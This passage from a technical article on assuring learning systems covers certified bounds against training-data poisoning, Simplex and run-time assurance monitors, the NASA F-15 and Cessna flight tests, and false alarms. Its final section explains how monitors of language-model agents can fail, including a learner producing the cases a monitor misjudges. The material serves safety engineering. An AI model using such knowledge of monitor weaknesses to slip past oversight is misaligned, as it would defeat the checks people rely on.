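The loss of flexibility matters more. In one experiment, a network had to learn a second pair of digits while keeping its accuracy on the first. With the standard box, it reached only 20% accuracy on the new pair. The researchers then used a small sample of the new data to identify which weights the second task would need, and enlarged the box in those directions. Average accuracy rose to 73%, although it varied widely between runs. Without the sample, the best average was 39%. So the largest box is not necessarily the most useful, because much of its size may come from weights that hardly affect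 the output.

The certified accuracy applies to a finite set of test cases. To extend it to new cases of the same kind, the engineer has to subtract a margin. With N cases and 99% confidence, a standard inequality gives a margin of √(ln 100 / (2N)), provided she did not also use those cases to choose the box. For 1,000 cases the margin is 4.8 percentage points, so a certified accuracy of 90% becomes 85.2%.

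Nothing guarantees accuracy on the new task or on inputs unlike the test cases. A box also preserves old behaviour even if that behaviour has become wrong. If spammers start to imitate messages that a filter must always accept, the filter cannot learn to reject the imitations.

### Calculating everywhere that training could lead

Engineers can calculate a box that contains every setting the learner could reach, instead of choosing a box and forcing the learner to stay in it. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) introduced a general way to do this in order to bound the damage an attacker could cause by changing some of the training data. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to cases where someone removes or replaces examples.

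The method follows training step by step from the known starting weights, so the first box is a single point. At each step, it calculates a range for the network's outputs, then a range for the change each example would make to the weights, and then a range for the average change over the current batch. Adding this last range to the previous box gives the next box. If an attacker can replace up to n examples in a batch with anything, training must also limit how much any one example can move each weight, because a single extreme example could otherwise have an unlimited effect.

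Sosnin and colleagues report that each interval operation takes at most four times as long as the ordinary one. But the boxes can become much too large. Suppose a learner has a single weight, which moves a tenth of the way towards the average of ten targets at each step. All the targets lie between 0 and 1, and an attacker can replace one of the ten each time, which shifts the average by at most 0.1. The table compares how far the attacker can actually move the weight with the limit from simple interval arithmetic.

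| Steps | Largest possible change | Interval limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.088 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 1,378 |

The learner gradually forgets each replaced target, so the true change never exceeds 0.1. Interval arithmetic doesn't capture this forgetting because it lets the old weight and the correction vary independently, even though the correction depends on the old weight. After 50 steps, its bound is too loose to be useful for a weight that can only lie between 0 and 1. Sosnin and colleagues describe shapes that are more precise than boxes because they keep track of how the weights depend on each other. Using the most precise of these shapes requires solving problems for which no generally fast method is known.

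Their guarantee also assumes the same starting weights, training settings and order of data. They say they could relax these assumptions, but this would require more computing and give looser bounds. The guarantee already covers some changes of order. Swapping two examples between batches replaces one example in each, so a bound that allows one arbitrary replacement per batch includes that swap. Changing the order within a batch has no effect, because the learner uses the batch's average.

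Bounds are much harder to prove for an online learner that updates after every input, because each batch contains a single example and covering every history means allowing every example to change. If one input can move a weight by at most 0.01, the weight could be up to 1 from its starting value after 100 inputs and up to 100 from it after 10,000. If the system runs indefinitely, the calculated box of possible weights keeps growing unless something else limits them, such as an update rule that provably forgets old inputs or a fixed box to which the system clips the weights after every update.

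## Monitoring the system while it runs

Engineers can let a learner's weights change freely, rather than clipping them, and limit what the learner can do to the world around it. They connect the learner to the rest of the system through a switch, and a runtime monitor checks a stated condition many times a second. When the condition fails, the switch gives control to a simpler fallback controller that engineers have verified separately.

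Runtime monitoring avoids the need to test every input sequence because the safety argument does not depend on the learned state. The team verifies the monitor, the switch and the fallback controller, none of which learns, and assumes that the learner might output anything. If the system is safe under that assumption, it is safe whatever inputs the learner has received.

### The Simplex design

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this arrangement in the 1990s and named it Simplex. In a 2001 article, Sha gave the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses the simpler control laws of the older Boeing 747. Neither controller learns, but the same reasoning applies to a controller that learns.

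The guarantee needs three conditions:

1. The monitor measures every quantity that determines whether the system is about to become unsafe.
2. The switch happens early enough for the fallback controller to act.
3. The fallback controller keeps the system safe from every state in which it might take over.

For example, suppose a learner drives a vehicle towards a stationary obstacle. A device that the learner cannot override caps the speed at 20 metres per second. The fallback controller brakes at 5 m/s², and 0.2 seconds pass between the monitor's reading and the start of braking. At top speed, the vehicle needs

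20 × 0.2 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 4 + 40 = 44 metres

to stop. If the monitor switches when the obstacle is still at least 44 metres away, the vehicle cannot hit it. The learner may even have learned to accelerate towards obstacles. A tester can check the monitor's comparison with a few distances around the boundary, as with the thermostat.

The table shows what happens if one of the three conditions fails and the monitor still switches at a reading of 44 metres.

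| What goes wrong | Distance needed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44 m | no impact |
| The sensor reads 5 m too far | 49 m | 7.1 m/s |
| The delay is 0.5 s | 50 m | 7.7 m/s |
| Ice reduces braking to 1 m/s² | 204 m | 17.9 m/s |

A fixed threshold of 44 metres would make the vehicle useless in traffic. The designer could instead calculate the threshold from the current speed v, as 0.2v + v²/10, which gives 12 metres at 10 m/s. But the learner might accelerate during the delay before the brakes act. If it can gain 3 m/s every second, it can reach 10.6 m/s in that time, and the vehicle would then need 13.3 metres to stop.

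In this design, the past matters only through physical quantities that a designer can name and measure. Suppose a drone's fallback is to fly home. If the learner flies around for an hour first, the battery may not have enough charge for the return flight. The monitor therefore has to track the battery charge as well as the drone's position, but it can ignore everything the drone has learned.

### The aviation standard for run-time assurance

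*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the standards organisation ASTM, sets requirements for this design, which it calls run-time assurance, in unmanned aircraft. ASTM still lists the edition as active. The standard covers any "complex function" that has not gone through accepted aviation design practices, such as learning software or an off-the-shelf part. The monitor, the switch, the fallback controller and a component that checks incoming data must all meet the level of assurance set by a safety assessment. The complex function is exempt from that requirement, and its maker can upgrade it after certification with fewer changes to the approval.

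In one of the standard's examples, the complex function is a human pilot. US Air Force F-16s carry a system that lets the pilot fly until a collision with the ground is imminent. An autopilot then takes control, flies a recovery manoeuvre, and returns control once the aircraft's path is clear of the terrain. This system does not require testing every sequence of experiences a pilot might have had, which would be impossible.

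The standard distinguishes the limit that the system must never cross from the threshold at which the fallback takes over. For the vehicle, the limit is contact with the obstacle and the threshold is 44 metres. ASTM describes four possible outcomes. In the first, the learner never reaches the threshold. In the second, it does, and the fallback brings the system back and returns control. In the third, the fallback keeps the system safe but has to stay in control. In the fourth, the fallback cannot hold the system within the limit, and the run-time assurance has failed.

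The designer must also calculate where the guarantee applies:

coverage = (conditions that some fallback can handle) ∩ (conditions in which some monitor can detect trouble)

Coverage here means the share of operating conditions in which a component works, rather than the share of inputs tested. Suppose a vehicle's monitor works in 95% of driving conditions and its brakes are good enough in 90%. Both then work together in 85% to 90% of conditions. The designer must ensure that the system operates only in those conditions. If the brakes aren't good enough on ice, for example, that means keeping the vehicle off icy roads or adding a fallback that can handle them.

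### Outputs, inputs and learning

The stopping monitor checks the effects of the learner's outputs, so it needs no access to the weights. However, some problems grow for a long time before they appear in the outputs. *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (Nguyen, 2018) describes parameter drift, in which a disturbance makes a learned parameter grow without limit while the control signal stays within bounds.

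Other monitors check the inputs. In novelty detection, a program flags data unlike the examples it has been given. Researchers who studied a learning controller for a NASA F-15 built a detector that draws a boundary around examples of normal data, and reported that it identified failures accurately and in real time. But novelty detection can flag new inputs that are harmless, and it can miss a harmful sequence made up entirely of familiar inputs, such as the ten ordinary "up" inputs that were enough to make the one-weight learner dangerous.

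A monitor can also examine the learning itself, by checking whether the weights are settling or how certain the learner should be about its answers. This can reveal errors that a check on predictions would miss. In Tiwari's recursive least squares example, every prediction was correct although the estimate was wrong. The inputs were all multiples of (1, −1), so they determine the difference between the two unknown numbers but give no information about their sum. Suppose the learner starts with independent uncertainties about the two numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1. Its uncertainty about the output for (1, −1) falls towards 0, but its uncertainty about the output for (1, 0) never falls below 0.71. A monitor that calculated these uncertainties would show that the learner's answer for (1, 0) was still uncertain.

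A monitor can check a proof's assumptions in a similar way. Tiwari's proof for the F-15 controller requires d, the error in the network's correction, to stay between −1 and 1. Rearranging his equation gives d = de/dt + Kₚe + KᵢI, so a monitor could estimate d from the measured rotation error e, its rate of change and its running total I. Sensor noise would make the rate of change hard to measure.

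Wilkinson and colleagues recommend a combination of such safeguards for their example flight controller:

| Safeguard | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Confidence tool | Measures how well the network's weights have converged |
| Envelope tool | Predicts regions of instability so that the aircraft can avoid them |
| Range limiters | Keep inputs and learned parameters within set ranges |
| Stability and convergence monitor | Starts a recovery if learning becomes unstable, an assumption fails or computing resources run short |
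| Engagement logic | Lets the adaptive controller act only when appropriate |
| Fader | Makes the change between conventional and adaptive control gradual |
| Dead band | Stops learning when the inputs contain little useful information |

They also suggest letting the adaptive controller learn before it takes control, so that the system does not have to disturb the aircraft to gather data when a failure occurs. Their list is a design proposal, and they did not test the safeguards together.

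### NASA's F-15 programme

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System programme tried several of these ideas on a heavily modified F-15. According to SpaceNews, the software was meant to compare the aircraft's behaviour with a database of normal behaviour and adjust the controls to compensate for damage. Engineers could imitate damage using the aircraft's canards, which are small additional control surfaces in front of the wings.

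The second version of the controller, described by Gupta, Guenther and colleagues, combines the pilot's commands with sensor readings to determine how fast the aircraft should roll, pitch and yaw. It then uses a model of the aircraft to calculate which movements of the control surfaces should produce those rates. The neural network learns to correct any difference between the intended rates and the actual ones.

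The confidence tool uses the data to calculate a probability distribution for the network's weights. From this it derives an interval around the network's correction, and a narrower interval means a more certain estimate. In a simulator test at 20,000 feet and three quarters of the speed of sound, the interval was narrow during normal flight. It widened sharply after a canard failed and the pilot moved the stick back and forth, then narrowed again as the network learned from further commands.

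This is the behaviour an engineer would want, but the test covered only one failure and does not show how often the tool would raise a false alarm. The failure became apparent through the pilot's stick movements, so the tool might react later in steady flight, when there is little new data. A narrow interval is reliable only if the statistical model behind it still describes the aircraft.

In separate simulations, Gupta and colleagues varied how the canards responded and compared the aircraft's motion with the network on and off. The network noticeably reduced the jolt from failures that reversed the canards' response. It did not reduce the smaller jolts from failures in the other direction or change how the aircraft responded to the pilot afterwards. A monitor that reports successful learning therefore does not show how much the learning has helped.

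For the flights, the aircraft had separate software for a conventional mode and for an enhanced mode that ran the research controller (Bosworth, *F-15 IFCS*). *Design of safety monitor schemes for a fault tolerant flight control system* describes logic that used flight conditions and measures of the controller's performance to check whether the aircraft could safely move from conventional to research control, and then from normal flight to a simulated failure. NASA also limited the range of flight conditions for the tests.

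The results were mixed. When engineers used the canards to make the aircraft less stable in flight, adaptation improved its stability margins. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) examines a simulated failure of a stabilator, a movable tail surface. Nguyen notes that the programme had pilot-induced oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses keep reinforcing each other. The pilot and the network were both adapting, so a tool that monitored only the network might have detected no problem while the two together were unstable.

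The software simulated failures by holding or biasing control surfaces that still worked, so ending the simulation restored a healthy aircraft that the conventional controller could fly. An aircraft with real damage could not be restored this way.

### A learning controller in a passenger jet

*Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) gives the detailed results of the Cessna Citation flights. The controller used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that reduce a penalty or increase a reward. It started each trial with no knowledge of the aircraft. For about the first 20 seconds, it moved the control surfaces in a set pattern and estimated how the aircraft responded. It then used these estimates to learn commands that would make the aircraft follow a required rate of pitch or roll.

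The team flew 21 trials in November 2022 and August 2023. In some, the controller learned in stages and froze the results of each stage before starting the next. In the others, it kept learning throughout.

| Method | Movement | Trials | Marked as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn in stages, then freeze | Pitch | 7 | 2 |
| Learn in stages, then freeze | Roll | 3 | 3 |
| Keep learning | Pitch | 3 | 0 |
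| Keep learning | Roll | 8 | 0 |

In both failed pitch trials, the controller had learned the effect of the elevator, the surface that controls pitch, with the wrong sign. It froze this wrong estimate and then moved the elevator in the wrong direction, which took the aircraft out of normal flight. During the roll trials, the aircraft drifted away from level flight before the controller had learned enough to correct it.

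The monitor in these flights, which the researchers call a watchdog, was a display that compared the learned model's predictions with the sensor readings. An engineer watched it on a laptop and could intervene if the two diverged, so a person decided whether to switch. Konatala and colleagues found this real-time monitoring essential and suggest extending it to other learned quantities.

An automatic monitor could have caught the pitch error by checking the sign of the estimate. On this aircraft, a positive elevator movement should always produce a negative pitch rate, so any estimate with the opposite sign is wrong, whatever the system's history. But the continuous learner could control the aircraft despite errors in these estimates, so a monitor that disengaged it whenever the sign was wrong might have ended some successful flights.

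The team also changed its test signals and timing between trials, and flew most of the continuous-learning trials on the last day, so these differences may explain why continuous learning seems to do better than freezing in the table. Even if the 11 successes were independent samples of normal use, they would show with 99% confidence only that fewer than 34% of such trials fail. Until a team has much more evidence, it has to rely on people and equipment outside the learner to keep these flights safe.

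### False alarms and late switches

A monitor that checks a condition ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, the monitor will wrongly take control from the learner 3.6 times an hour. At one false alarm in a million checks, this happens about once every 28 hours. Even at that rate, if real danger arises once in 10,000 hours, there will be about 360 false alarms for each real one.

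Each unnecessary switch can cause harm. A vehicle that brakes hard on a clear road may be hit from behind, and people who have seen hundreds of false alarms may turn the monitor off. Wilkinson and colleagues call for careful evaluation of false and missed alarms, particularly if an alarm triggers an automatic response. ASTM recommends that the system's specification state an acceptable false alarm rate.

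Sounding the alarm later causes fewer false alarms but leaves less time to act. At 20 m/s, each 4 metres added to the threshold gives another 0.2 seconds. If a person has to notice the danger and takes 1.5 seconds to respond, the threshold must be 70 metres instead of 44, and far more harmless situations will set off the alarm.

Rapid switching between the learner and the fallback is also dangerous. The aircraft gains P and Q were each stable on their own, but alternating between them doubled the deviation at every step. ASTM tells designers to prevent frequent switching. A common solution is two thresholds. For example, the vehicle could start braking at 44 metres but return control to the learner only when the road is clear for 60 metres.

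The monitor and the learner may also fail together. Suppose the learner does something dangerous once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one danger in 1,000. If these failures were independent, an accident would occur about once in a million hours. But suppose a tenth of the learner's dangerous actions happen because its camera has fogged up, and the monitor misses all of these because it uses the same camera. Accidents would then occur at least once in 10,000 hours, a hundred times as often. Separate sensors reduce this risk. So does a separate computer, since a learner that used up a shared computer's memory or processing time could stop the monitor from running.

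### When there is no safe fallback

A ground vehicle can usually stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback controller must be able to fly it. This is a serious problem for controllers that learn after damage, because conventional controllers may be unable to fly the damaged aircraft safely from every state. The guarantee then fails in the situation engineers wanted the learner for. If a conventional controller can do this, the learner may improve performance but is not needed for survival.

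Wilkinson and colleagues write that when learning only refines an estimate used for efficiency, a monitor can replace a value outside its allowed range with a fixed one from the middle of the range. Engineers still have to show that the sudden change is safe. When the learner directly adjusts how the aircraft responds to its controls, Wilkinson and colleagues say a backup may be impossible, and the case for safety may rest entirely on analysis done before the system enters service. In 2020, the aerospace research cooperative AVSI described a project to determine when a Simplex design cannot work.

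A designer can sometimes create a fallback by restricting where the system operates. An unmanned aircraft over open water might be allowed to shut down its engine and descend by parachute. The same action over a city could kill someone, so the guarantee would hold only for flights over water. A hospital could also fall back on a doctor's judgement if its prediction model fails, provided enough doctors are available when the alarm sounds.

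Run-time assurance also does not make the learner useful. A vehicle whose learner constantly drives towards obstacles would be safe but would keep braking. ASTM warns designers not to use the method as a substitute for good design of the complex function. Designers still need sample histories to find out how often the fallback takes over and whether it does so more often as the system learns.

### Harms that are hard to measure

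The stopping monitor works because distance is easy to measure and predicts the harm before it happens. Nguyen says the main challenges for monitoring tools are knowing what to monitor and how to draw useful conclusions from it. Both are much harder when the system's output is advice. A monitor on a medical system can reject a drug dose above the legal maximum, but it cannot detect a normal dose of the wrong drug, and evidence of that mistake may appear only weeks later. Withholding the advice is safe only if the patient can wait for treatment.

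A fixed rule can block a language-model agent from making a payment above a set amount. But recognising that a series of individually permitted actions will cause harm requires judgement that is difficult to write as a rule.

Developers may train another model as a monitor to make such judgements. If they freeze the monitor and it considers only the current input or a short window, they can test it on random samples like any other frozen model. But a low average error rate is weaker than the guarantee in the stopping example, because the learner may produce the unusual cases that the monitor misjudges. The F-15 novelty detector also has this weakness, because its boundary comes from examples.

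If the monitor keeps learning, its answers depend on its past inputs, so it can't be tested on every input sequence either. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when a reading differs from its running average by more than 1. After each reading, the average moves halfway towards it. Both start at 0, and the reading then rises by 0.4 at every step. The difference grows from 0.4 to 0.6 and then 0.7, but never exceeds 0.8. After 100 steps the reading has reached 40, and the detector has not raised an alarm. A detector with a fixed limit of 1 on the reading would have raised an alarm at the third step, but it would also have done so if the change was harmless.
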